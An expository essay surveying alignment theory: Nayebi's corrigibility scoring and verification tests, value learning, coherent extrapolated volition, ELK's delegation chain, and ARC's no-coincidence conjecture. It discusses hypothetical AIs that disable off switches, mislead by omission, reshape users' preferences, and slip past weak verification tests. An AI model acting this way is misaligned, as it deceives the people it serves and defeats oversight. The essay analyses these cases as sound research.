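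The theorems are good evidence that the shutdown requirements conflict with one model of rational agency, but weak evidence that the requirements can't all be met. The coin-collecting agents show that an agent can be neutral about shutdown and still competent in a narrow sense. But if "competently" includes running for longer whenever that would produce more, as Thorstad thinks it often should, neutrality and competence conflict again. Whether Thornley's three requirements are consistent therefore depends on what "competently" means in the third.

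### Nayebi's guarantees

Nayebi proposes a design that meets the 2015 requirements by giving an AI five separate scores, with weights that make the earlier ones matter more:

1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting or switching itself off without asking.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing whether the off switch is likely to work.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the AI says is true, −1 otherwise.
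4. Low impact: a penalty of up to 1 for changing how achievable a range of other goals are.
5. Usefulness: the score for the ordinary task.

Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1, and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. An AI that waits for approval scores lowest if it lies, has the maximum impact and fails at its task, for a total of 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. If it acts without approval, it scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so waiting always scores higher, whatever its task score. Nayebi proves that for a single round of interaction, any weights with large enough gaps between them produce an AI that always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, keeps its impact to a minimum, and then does its task as well as it can.

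The guarantee about truth also requires the AI to know which of its statements are false, because Nayebi's proof replaces each false statement with a true one or with silence. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that a container is sealed, and that saying so raises the chance of approval for a task worth 1 point from 30% to 95%. Saying so gains an expected 0.65 points on the task and loses an expected 0.08 on truthfulness, from a 1% chance of scoring −4 instead of +4. The best policy is therefore to say it, which is honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition even though the statement will be false 1% of the time.

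The design also permits one of the disputed forms of manipulation. If several true messages have equally low impact, the AI picks the one with the highest expected task score, given the person's likely reply. It could therefore mention the 40 deliveries and not the leak. Nayebi recognises that a true message can leave out crucial information and relies on the low-impact score to limit the harm, but that score measures changes in what is achievable, not what the manager understands.

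For longer interactions, Nayebi bounds the chance of a violation when the AI learns its scores imperfectly, but the bound applies only to a very short-sighted AI. Let γ be the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now, and let B be the largest total score possible in one round. Every safety margin must be larger than 2γB/(1 − γ). One margin is at most the weight on low impact, and B is more than four times that weight because it also includes three heavier weights. So γ must be below 1/9, although Nayebi suggests that values up to 1/3 can work. Nayebi's remedy for larger values of γ is to clip the scores, but this also shrinks the margins. The bound also grows rapidly with time. With γ = 1/20, ten rounds multiply the effect of any error by more than 500 billion.

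Nayebi also considers an AI that attackers have modified. A reduction from the halting problem shows that no algorithm can tell, for every such AI and environment, whether the AI will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi therefore restricts the question to a limited number of steps and concludes that a randomised test can efficiently decide whether the chance of a violation within those steps is exactly zero.

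The test in the proof runs the AI many times, adds some noise to protect privacy, and certifies the AI if the estimated rate of violations is below one in four. An AI that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs would almost always pass. Testing whether the chance of a violation is exactly zero is much harder. Suppose an AI feeds a random input to a neural network and disables its off switch if the output is a forbidden one. Its chance of a violation is zero only if the network is safe on every input, and deciding whether that is true is coNP-complete.

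Random testing can still rule out frequent violations efficiently, but it requires a program that recognises a violation. Such a program is easy to write for a disabled off switch. For gradual loss of control, Nayebi uses a running total, to which each action adds an amount set by the designer. If the designer sets that amount to zero for flattering the manager, the verifier would find no violation however often the AI did it.

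## Value learning and the human's true values

An AI that understood what the warehouse manager really valued would need fewer rules about buttons and flattery. Value learning aims to build such an AI by inferring people's values from evidence. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) surveys papers on aligning AI models with values and finds that 79% neither define nor describe values, yet 90% treat them as measurable. Typically, a language model writes two responses to a prompt, and human raters or another model compare them. Of the papers that used pools of human raters, 77% do not state how many raters there were.

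The phrase "the human's true values" implies that values exist before anyone asks about them, that each person or group has a single set, and that the set stays the same while an AI learns it and acts on it. Each of these claims is false in some cases.

### Whether values exist before anyone asks

People sometimes seem to make up a preference on the spot. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. It also cites evidence that people assess their own values differently when the same questions come in a different order.

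Suppose a shopper would pay £20 for a box of chocolates after writing down the number 85, but only £12 after writing down 15. A researcher who repeated the test a hundred times would become more certain of both figures, but wouldn't learn which one was the true value of the chocolates to the shopper, or whether there is one at all.

That doesn't show that people make up all their values, since no number is likely to make the shopper prefer food poisoning to chocolates. As with heaps of sand, there can be clear cases at either end even if there is no fact about the exact boundary.

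Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The argument may have helped them discover what they had valued all along or given them a new preference.

A realist about values would say that people have true values to discover. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) fits this view because it defines values as systematic preferences, so that people consistently choose the option with the highest value. Under this definition, a researcher can be wrong about someone's values. But if an irrelevant number changes how much a shopper is willing to pay, the shopper has no systematic preference about the price, so the definition does not settle disputed cases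 like this one.

On an idealising view, a person's values are what they would want under better conditions. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* mentions knowing more, having time to consider more arguments, and more self-control. This explains how people can be mistaken about what they want. For example, the shopper might refuse the chocolates if told they contain nuts. But someone has to choose the conditions. Arbital excludes arguments that work by "hacking my brain", which requires the same distinction between persuasion and manipulation that nobody could make for the warehouse manager.

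Constructivists hold that people form their values by choosing, reflecting and negotiating. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) leans toward this view, proposing systems that help users articulate and contest values as they arise. The view fits the pricing experiment well, but it changes the AI's task. If the shopper has no price until someone asks, the AI can only predict the price by predicting how the conversation will go, and it can influence that conversation if it takes part.

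The experiments don't settle which view is right. An idealiser can reply that the shopper would name a single price after learning how irrelevant numbers influence people. Someone would have to test that, and the result might depend on how the researcher explained the influence.

### Conflict within and between people

One person can have firm wishes that contradict each other. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, calls this "muddle" and gives the example of someone who won't want a banana if they get one but will complain if they don't. A complete record of this person's wishes would contain the contradiction, so collecting more data would not remove it.

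Groups can have the same problem even when every member is consistent. Suppose an AI advises a village that must choose between building a park, a clinic or a road. Ana ranks them park, clinic, road. Ben ranks them clinic, road, park. Cara ranks them road, park, clinic. Two of the three prefer the park to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to the road, and two prefer the road to the park. If the village votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins.

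The AI can know all three rankings perfectly and still not know what "the village" wants, because the answer depends on the voting procedure. Großmann cites Eckersley, who uses voting theorems to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand. The problem is overconstrained if we insist on all the demands. Dropping one can make it solvable, but reasonable people may disagree about which one.

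### When an AI system changes what people want

Values also change over time, and an AI can cause the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by replacing a person's single reward function with a family of them, R<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every θ that the person could reach.

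In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob now wants the AI never to show him any, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would want the AI always to show them to him, even if he later lost interest.

A natural objective is to add up how satisfied Bob is at each moment. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob dislikes it. It also changes him, so each later one scores +100. Over ten rounds the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly use an objective like this.

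The AI could instead judge everything by Bob's initial preferences. That protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, but if he already believes them, the AI will keep him a conspiracy theorist forever. This approach also works badly for Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being one.

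In these examples the AI knows every reward function exactly, so the difficulty is not a lack of data. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story can change which of Bob's selves people side with, even when the mathematics stays the same. The correct objective may therefore depend on something the model leaves out, such as whether the influence was legitimate.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change. Some reward undesirable influence on those preferences, and others are so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing. All eight fail, but another definition might work, and Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. Even without a theory of what would be optimal, people usually find acceptable ways to help friends whose preferences change.

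### Planners and rewards

Even if someone has a single, stable set of values, their behaviour may not reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a combination of a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and weaknesses. If π is the person's behaviour in every situation, then

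p(R) = π.

They assume that the AI knows π perfectly and has to work out R. Suppose a person can order only dessert or fruit, and always orders dessert. The table gives three explanations for this choice.

| Planner | Reward for dessert | Reward for fruit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Dessert |
| Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Dessert |
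| Takes dessert whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Dessert |

Watching the person for longer cannot help, because the AI can already predict every order. Asking them doesn't help by itself either, because saying "I regret the dessert" is also behaviour. It is evidence of regret only if the AI assumes that the person's planner makes them say what they mean.

This uncertainty can lead to large losses. Suppose an assistant serves dessert with probability q and fruit otherwise, and the person values one option at 1 and the other at −1. The assistant's expected loss compared with the best choice is 2(1 − q) if the person prefers dessert and 2q if they prefer fruit. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected loss of 1 in both cases, which is half the worst possible loss, and any other q gives a larger loss in one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, without assumptions about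 the reward, no policy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum.

Scientists usually deal with rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. They show that this preference does not pick out the right pair:

1. Any correct pair is enough to work out the behaviour π, by applying the planner to the reward. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
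2. Given π, a few extra lines produce each of the pairs in the table. For example, one can give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any correct pair can be.
3. Given any pair (p, R), a few extra lines reverse both parts, so that the planner −p pursues the opposite of the reward it receives. The reversed pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour and is about equally simple.

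Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite. This assumes that program length is measured in a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person is much more complex than the pairs in the table, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. They present this as a conjecture and support it partly with the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. The result about opposites does not depend on this conjecture.

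An AI therefore needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational. One common assumption is that people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value to them. If someone orders dessert on nine evenings out of ten and fruit on the other, this assumption implies that they value dessert more than fruit by ln 9, or about 2.2. It gives the same answer even if they are giving in to temptation every time they order dessert, because it treats mistakes as random.

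People judge each other's wishes and mistakes, often in similar ways, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would let an AI infer the rest from data. But they cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so the choice of assumptions may be controversial.

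### Three robots that order dessert

The theorem is about evidence, and it leaves open whether there is a true reward to find. Consider three robots that always order dessert:

- The first robot's program gives dessert a higher score than fruit, and the robot orders whatever scores highest.
- The second robot's program gives fruit a higher score and makes a plan to order it, but a faulty circuit interrupts the plan whenever the menu includes something sweet.
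- The third robot's program contains a single instruction, "order dessert". It has no scores and makes no plans.

An observer in the restaurant cannot tell the three robots apart. An engineer could open either of the first two and find out what it was trying to order, so the observer's problem is underdetermined in those cases. For the third, there is nothing more to find, so the question of what it "really" wants has no precise answer unless someone decides to count its behaviour as a preference.

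Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies equally to all three robots, so it cannot show which of them people resemble. People may resemble different robots on different questions. For example, someone who plans to stop smoking and then lights a cigarette looks like the second robot, while the shopper with two prices for chocolates looks more like the third.

Looking inside a robot would not always reveal what it wants. A robot might store a higher number for fruit than for the alternative, yet always take the option with the lower number. One engineer could conclude that the robot wants fruit and always fails to get it, while another could conclude that higher numbers mark options the robot wants to avoid. The second interpretation is more natural, but choosing it also requires an assumption about what makes a number a reward.

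### Extrapolating what people would want

Several researchers have tried to define the target of value learning directly. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B.

Yudkowsky extends this to an AI that would act for all of humanity by following people's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what they would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wanted to be, and had developed further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed and were predictable. The strength of a wish would count as well as the number of people who shared it, so a strong and settled wish of 10% of people could outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60%.

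Very little of this is precise. Yudkowsky calls the extrapolation method "something complicated" and his measures of disagreement and uncertainty ad hoc. One requirement is that the method use only the parts of people that they would want it to use, but more than one method can meet this requirement. Suppose Fred hates his neighbour Steve. If the AI extrapolates Fred without the hatred, the resulting Fred would want the AI to ignore it, but if the AI includes the hatred, the resulting Fred might want it included.

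Nobody could calculate the whole extrapolation either, since it includes how billions of people would influence one another. Yudkowsky's AI would therefore estimate how unpredictable the result was and be more willing to prevent outcomes than to cause them. If there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI might stop people from destroying cheesecakes but would not fill their lives with them.

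The definition captures what people mean in simple cases like the two boxes, where Fred would agree as soon as he learned the facts. It is less convincing when the original person could not understand the extrapolated one. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says one of the main problems is that human values may not converge, and reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately. The proposal does provide for failure, since the AI would have to call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate.

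### Leaving the question to a simulated person

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) takes a more exact approach. It builds on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which an AI's goal comes from a procedure for working out what is good. In Christiano's procedure, a simulated person thinks in an imaginary environment with enormous resources, and the AI's goal is whatever they eventually decide. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a compact version, in which the utility of a world is how good someone would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

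If the simulated mind, its surroundings and the method for recording its decision are all exact programs, the decision is a mathematical fact, like a very distant digit of π. It may be just as impossible to calculate, since the simulated person might think for thousands of years using simulated computers far larger than any that could exist. The specification also needs a rule for the case where the person never decides.

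An AI could still act sensibly without running the simulation. It could be almost certain, for example, that the person would not decide to kill everyone. The main advantage of a definition that nobody can compute is that it gives the AI something exact to make estimates about.

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano formalises a safe way to delegate the extrapolation to simulated people, but not the extrapolation itself. The simulated people might go mad, give in to social pressure, or talk themselves into something terrible. Their conclusion would then be correct by definition, even though an onlooker would call it a mistake. So what the simulated people decide cannot be exactly what people mean by their true values, even if the two usually agree.

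To Christiano's knowledge, the proposal was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He doesn't present it as an adequate solution.

### Finding preferences in a physical world

Christiano's procedure starts with a particular person, but *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (Oesterheld, 2015) starts with physics. Preference utilitarianism is the view that people should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Oesterheld defines it for a world, like the Game of Life, whose cells change according to fixed rules and where nothing is labelled as a person or a preference.

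The formula considers every structure s, meaning any finite pattern of cells, and every utility function u that s might have. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that s has u:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) P(u) / P(s).

P(u) is how plausible the goal is in itself, with simpler goals more plausible. P(s | u) is how likely a roughly rational designer would be to choose s in order to achieve u. The welfare of s in a history h of the world is then the average of its possible utilities,

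U<sub>s</sub> = Σ<sub>u</sub> P(u | s) u(h),

and the formula adds up the welfare of every structure at every moment.

Suppose a small machine might want its surroundings warm or cold, and both goals are equally plausible at the start. A designer who wanted warmth would choose this machine 3% of the time, and one who wanted cold would choose it 1% of the time. The machine then wants warmth with probability 75%. If the history is worth 10 to a machine that wants warmth and 2 to one that wants cold, this machine's welfare is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. If warmth had a starting probability of 20% instead, its welfare would be about 5.4.

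Oesterheld acknowledges that these starting probabilities are subjective, and that "true intentions" do not really exist in a purely physical world. The formula therefore gives one exact definition for each choice of probabilities. It also depends on how one compares utilities between individuals. Doubling all of someone's utilities leaves their preferences unchanged but doubles their weight in the total, a problem Oesterheld leaves aside.

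No computer could evaluate the formula. A region of 300 cells contains 2<sup>300</sup> sets of cells to consider, and the standard way of assigning higher probability to simpler goals is uncomputable. For an infinite history, the sum can grow without limit or depend on the order of its terms.

The formula also does not establish whether the person ordering dessert wants it. A rational designer who wanted people to eat fruit would not create someone who always orders dessert, so under the formula the person would probably count as wanting dessert. The assumption about the designer plays the same role as a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's theory. In the mailing-list post *Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argues that people do not make decisions by expected utility at all, which makes any assumption of near-rationality doubtful.

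### Delegating to future selves

The ELK report suggests another definition, which relies on people continuing to live and learn. Christiano and colleagues assume that ELK is solved, so that an AI will answer clear questions about what would happen under each of its possible plans. They then build a chain:

1. The owner looks at the people they could become by tomorrow under the AI's various plans, and chooses the one they would most trust to decide. If one version has eaten and another has missed a meal, the owner might choose the one who has eaten.
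2. That future person makes the same kind of choice about who should decide next. They do not exist yet, so the AI predicts what they would say.
3. After many steps, the AI chooses the plan that it predicts the last person in the chain would like most.

Today's owner only has to judge whether tomorrow's version of themselves is in good shape, not what the distant future should look like. The person judging a possible future is also separate from the people living in it, so an AI could not improve its score by making the inhabitants easy to please, as it did with Bob.

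Christiano and colleagues say that the definition is not fully precise. The future is uncertain, so each person has to choose among different probabilities of successors, and someone must decide how to combine their opinions. The AI also has to predict what people would think in situations that may never happen.

No AI could predict in detail what people will think after centuries of reflection. Christiano and colleagues hope that it could instead keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to decide how to use these. That would be enough only if people are basically reasonable and staying safe is compatible with keeping up with less careful AI systems.

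Small errors can build up along the chain. If each day's choice has a one in 100,000 chance of sending someone irreversibly in a bad direction, there is about a 31% chance of this happening within a century. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already take the same kind of risk, since their choices today affect who they become tomorrow. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects AI to make growing up safe, but it doesn't answer the concern that AI could make the risks larger.

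One such risk is subtle manipulation. Suppose a brilliant AI shows someone a ten-second advertisement that makes them devote their life to paperclips five years later, and nothing looks wrong at any step. Christiano and colleagues would compare all the advertisements the person could just as easily have seen. The person would consider the paperclips a bad outcome after seeing almost any of them, so the AI should give little weight to the one version of the person who approves.

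This remedy fails if the healthy case is unusual. For example, if most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, averaging over possible atmospheres would favour the conclusions people reach when mad. Christiano and colleagues suggest giving more weight to conditions like those in which people evolved. That seems sensible, but it relies on another judgement about which influences are legitimate.

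The chain captures what people mean if they trust their own growth more than any present description of their values. It does not guarantee a unique answer. Someone might grow into a monk under one plan and a politician under another, and the first choice of plan could decide everything that follows.

### Agreeing on a fixed target

Even if the target values were fixed, people and AI systems would still have to communicate about them. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper on communication limits, Nayebi (2025) assumes that people and AI systems face M tasks. For each task, a fixed function scores every possible state of the world between 0 and 1. The participants may begin with different beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of each score are close.

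For one person and one AI with a single task, Nayebi proves that the number of messages needed is at most proportional to

D + 1/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states, ε is the gap allowed between their estimates, and δ is the chance of failure. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe the state, D is about a billion. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the other term is only 10,000. Ten more facts would multiply D by 1,024. By contrast, Scott Aaronson had shown that two participants who start with the same beliefs need a number of messages that doesn't depend on D at all.

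This formula is an upper bound, so it shows that a certain method of reaching agreement is good enough but doesn't rule out a faster one. The barrier comes from Nayebi's lower bound, which shows that no method can avoid the overhead of exponentially many tasks or participants. For example, if there are 2<sup>40</sup> unrelated tasks and each needs at least one message, sending one message per second would take about 35,000 years.

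However, people rarely discuss tasks one at a time. A manager who tells a new employee "never block a fire exit" covers thousands of situations in one sentence, because those situations are related. Nayebi also discusses making agreement more feasible by avoiding such large sets of tasks. The lower bound is therefore a good reason not to seek agreement on every objective separately, but a weak reason not to seek it on a few important ones.

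Another limitation of Nayebi's definition of success is that the person and the AI succeed if their estimates are close, even if both are wrong. They also estimate the same function, so the bounds do not cover people who know all the facts and still want different things. In the village, Ana, Ben and Cara could exchange messages forever without discovering a mistake.

### Großmann's argument and the fair-process reply

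Großmann thinks these difficulties defeat the whole project. Großmann first argues that alignment is not well-defined, because people's values conflict, are hard to infer, and change over time, partly under the influence of AI. Großmann then claims that alignment is unsolvable even with a fixed target, based largely on the theorems about verification.

Großmann also warns against judging alignment by results. Suppose that in 2000 an AI had invented the transformer design behind language models, just as its developers intended. If transformers caused great harm decades later, a critic could call the AI misaligned in hindsight. By that standard, any failure would count as misalignment, and nobody could test the claim that an AI is misaligned. Großmann therefore proposes fixing the target in advance, as courts do when they judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time.

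Even a modest target can require a moral choice. To remove bias from a language model, researchers may delete the association between "receptionist" and "female" but keep the one between "queen" and "female". They first have to decide which associations are harmful stereotypes and which are part of a word's meaning.

These examples show that calling a system "aligned" is incomplete without saying what it should be aligned with. Großmann accepts that people can specify narrow targets, and the examples don't show that every target is vague. A target can also be useful without being unique. An AI that avoids killing people and seizing power would satisfy a very wide range of human values, although those goals also have borderline cases.

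One reply is that AI can be aligned with principles that come out of a fair process, rather than with a single set of values. Großmann attributes this view to Gabriel and Keeling, who accept that people's values differ. According to *AI and My Values* (2026), Gabriel describes the aim as finding fair principles that people would endorse on reflection, despite their different moral beliefs.

Großmann agrees that this is more plausible than assuming one correct value system, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process. That is true, but the new problem can be easier. Two children who can't agree on how much cake each deserves may still agree that one should cut it and the other should choose first. Some processes, such as one that secretly discards half the votes, are unfair on any reasonable definition.

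The reply is weaker in the village example. The order of the votes decides whether the village gets a park, a clinic or a road, even though voting on two options at a time looks fair. Drawing lots for the order would treat all the residents equally and produce a definite answer, but that answer would depend partly on chance, so nobody could claim it was what the village had wanted all along.

A fair process therefore gives the AI a target, but it doesn't show that a true target existed beforehand. The AI can follow a legitimate decision even if that decision doesn't reveal anyone's deepest values. The decision also has to be the residents' own. If the AI predicts that Ana would change her mind after hearing about the noise from the clinic's ambulances, it can alter the result by choosing whether to mention the noise. The residents therefore need rules for what the AI tells them before they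 vote.

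## Replacing a vague problem with a precise one

Rules about what an AI may tell voters would need a definition of fair persuasion, and nobody has one. Researchers who face a gap like this can keep working with the vague idea or replace it with an exact definition. Friedl and colleagues chose an exact definition for honesty, and Oesterheld did so for preferences, but both had to leave something out. Whether the replacement is worthwhile depends partly on whether vagueness is a defect in a problem or a stage in research on it.

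### The record of theoretical problems

Christiano thinks the vagueness of worst-case alignment is temporary. In *My research methodology*, he argues that people have a surprisingly good record on problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, usually either solving them or coming to understand why they can't. A few problems, such as P versus NP, stay open for a long time, but even there researchers have proved that whole families of techniques cannot settle the question. He sees practical alignment as a messy engineering problem and worst-case alignment as more like a theory problem. If no method works, he hopes at least to find a simple case where misalignment seems inevitable and to explain why.

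This argument is one of several intuitions behind Christiano's optimism in 2021, when he gave worst-case alignment a 25–50% chance and ELK about 50%. He concedes that the statement of the alignment problem is "incredibly imprecise", which is a big reason for doubt. Nobody has defined what makes a failure story plausible, or which facts about the world a method may rely on. But he argues that the good record of theoretical problems doesn't depend on complete precision, and he feels that researchers are "groping towards" some precise problem.

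His main example is modern cryptography, which began with informal stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. Suppose a voter encrypts "yes" or "no" with a published key, and the method always turns the same word into the same code. An eavesdropper can't reverse the code, but can encrypt both words with the same key and see which result matches the voter's. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali replaced such stories with a definition, semantic security. Roughly, whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently work out about a message from its encrypted form, they could have worked out almost as well knowing only the message's length. The voter's method doesn't meet this definition, and any method with a published key has to use randomness to meet it.

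Cryptographers also tried a definition that looks quite different. Under it, an encryption scheme is secure if someone who picks two messages of equal length and receives one of them encrypted can't guess which it is much better than by chance. The two definitions turned out to be equivalent. When separate attempts to make an idea precise produce equivalent definitions, the idea probably has an exact form. Alignment has few examples of this so far. The definitions of corrigibility disagree about important cases, and so do the formal definitions of people's values.

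The good record of theoretical problems is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a list of theorems and open conjectures leaves out the vague questions that nobody managed to make precise. Christiano acknowledges that theoretical computer science usually gets past the informal stage quickly, and that academics tend to pick tractable problems. He adds that very few people were working on alignment in his way, so slow progress didn't show that the problem was unusual. This argument was stronger in 2021 than it is now, after five more years of work.

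### Choosing which terms to define

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argues for working on definitions directly. Terms such as "agent", "optimization", "values" and "beliefs" come up repeatedly in the game between builder and breaker, and confusion about them seems to slow it down. For example, a builder and a breaker who disagree about what a model believes can't agree on whether its reporter is honest.

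In Demski's account, the game starts informally and becomes formal later, so researchers don't need to define everything first. They can sketch a plan for the whole alignment problem in English, then ask which words they need to define before anyone can judge it. It is a good sign if the breaker's best objection is a fiddly technical one, because a hopeless plan would have had a simpler flaw. Until researchers understand the main concepts, Demski prefers to state smaller problems informally, which leaves several formal versions possible. Otherwise, someone may solve an exact version that doesn't fit into any overall plan.

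John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, holds definitions to a stricter standard. As Demski describes his view, researchers should look for "true names", concepts that still capture what we mean when a powerful system optimises for them. Suppose a secret number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an engineer wants a device whose output reveals nothing about it. If the engineer asks an optimiser for an output that has zero correlation with the secret, it could return a device that outputs the secret's square. The correlation is zero, but an output of 0 reveals that the secret is 0. Requiring statistical independence would rule out this device and any other whose output carries information about the secret, so independence is a better definition of "reveals nothing".

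Demski agrees with much of this but thinks it "sounds like magic" and is too restrictive. Quantilizers are the counterexample. Their guarantee is useful when they choose from the best-scoring 1% of a trusted source's actions. If they chose from the best-scoring millionth, a catastrophe that the source would cause one time in a million could become certain. The guarantee fails under too much optimisation, but the theory specifies how much that is. A definition can therefore be good enough if people know when it stops working and can stay within that limit.

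### A conjecture about circuits

Timothy Gowers has informally proposed that there is a reason behind every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would assume that something explained it, even if they couldn't prove it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) relies on a similar belief in its research. A trained neural network performs far better than a random one, and ARC expects the trained network's structure to contain an explanation. But "outrageous coincidence" and "explanation" are vague. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Eric Neyman, 2025) gives an exact version of the principle.

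It concerns reversible circuits, which are built from logic gates that can all run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

For a circuit that scrambles its input thoroughly, this would be an extraordinary coincidence. If n is 10, 2<sup>20</sup> inputs, or 1,048,576, end in ten zeros. Each has about a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is about e<sup>−1,024</sup>, or 10<sup>−445</sup>. Some circuits have the property for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

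The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V, running in polynomial time, that takes a circuit C and a string of advice and meets two conditions:

1. For every C with property P, some advice string makes V accept, and the length of that string is at most polynomial in the size of C.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

A random circuit here could have n² layers of n gates, with each gate equally likely to be any of the 8!, or 40,320, reversible gates on three bits. The advice stands in for an explanation, and V for a person who understands it. For the circuit that flips every bit, V could check that each of the last n bits passes through a single gate that flips it.

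The 99% figure matters because if V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists expect to be false. For any ordinary circuit D that outputs a single bit, one can build a reversible circuit whose input has three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. This circuit changes nothing if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way only when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is therefore at least as hard as every problem in coNP.

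The weaker version lets V make some mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only 2<sup>n</sup> different inputs to the scrambled part then matter, and each has a 2<sup>−n</sup> chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros, so about 37% of such circuits have property P by chance. If nothing else distinguishes those circuits from the rest, V has to accept the rest too. The conjecture permits these mistakes because hardly any random circuits leave a third of their bits unchanged.

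ARC needed several attempts to find this statement. According to the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one early version, about graphs with surprisingly many triangles, turned out to be true, but for an uninteresting reason, because triangles are too simple to allow many kinds of explanation. The next version was about circuits with a single output bit that always output 1. Its first flaw was that deep random circuits often give the same output for every input, so always outputting 1 isn't surprising. Its second flaw was that even if these circuits behaved like random functions, V could ignore the advice and run the circuit on seven random inputs, since a random function would output 1 on all seven less than 1% of the time. Using more output bits fixed the second flaw, and using reversible circuits fixed both, as far as ARC knows.

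The conjecture appears to be still open as of December 2026. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, given an extra assumption, the conjecture would imply much stronger versions of itself. Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Neyman suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. Researchers might still find a particular V that seems to work.

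The precise version is useful even before it is resolved, because people who disagreed about a slogan now have a specific claim to test. ARC has also committed to taking the result seriously. If the conjecture is false for a deep reason, ARC may stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

The conjecture leaves a lot out. Trained networks are not random circuits, and the conjecture could be true even if nobody could ever find the advice. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano separates ARC's plan into two bets, that everything computers do has a good explanation and that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable. He considers the first very likely and the second less than 50–50. The conjecture bears only on the first. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete.

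### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC has not been able to do the same for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means detecting when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason. On most days, the SmartVault's camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If researchers had an explanation of why the AI normally expects to see one, they could check whether it also covers today's plan. A plan to install a glass copy should fail that check, even if nobody has thought of glass copies.

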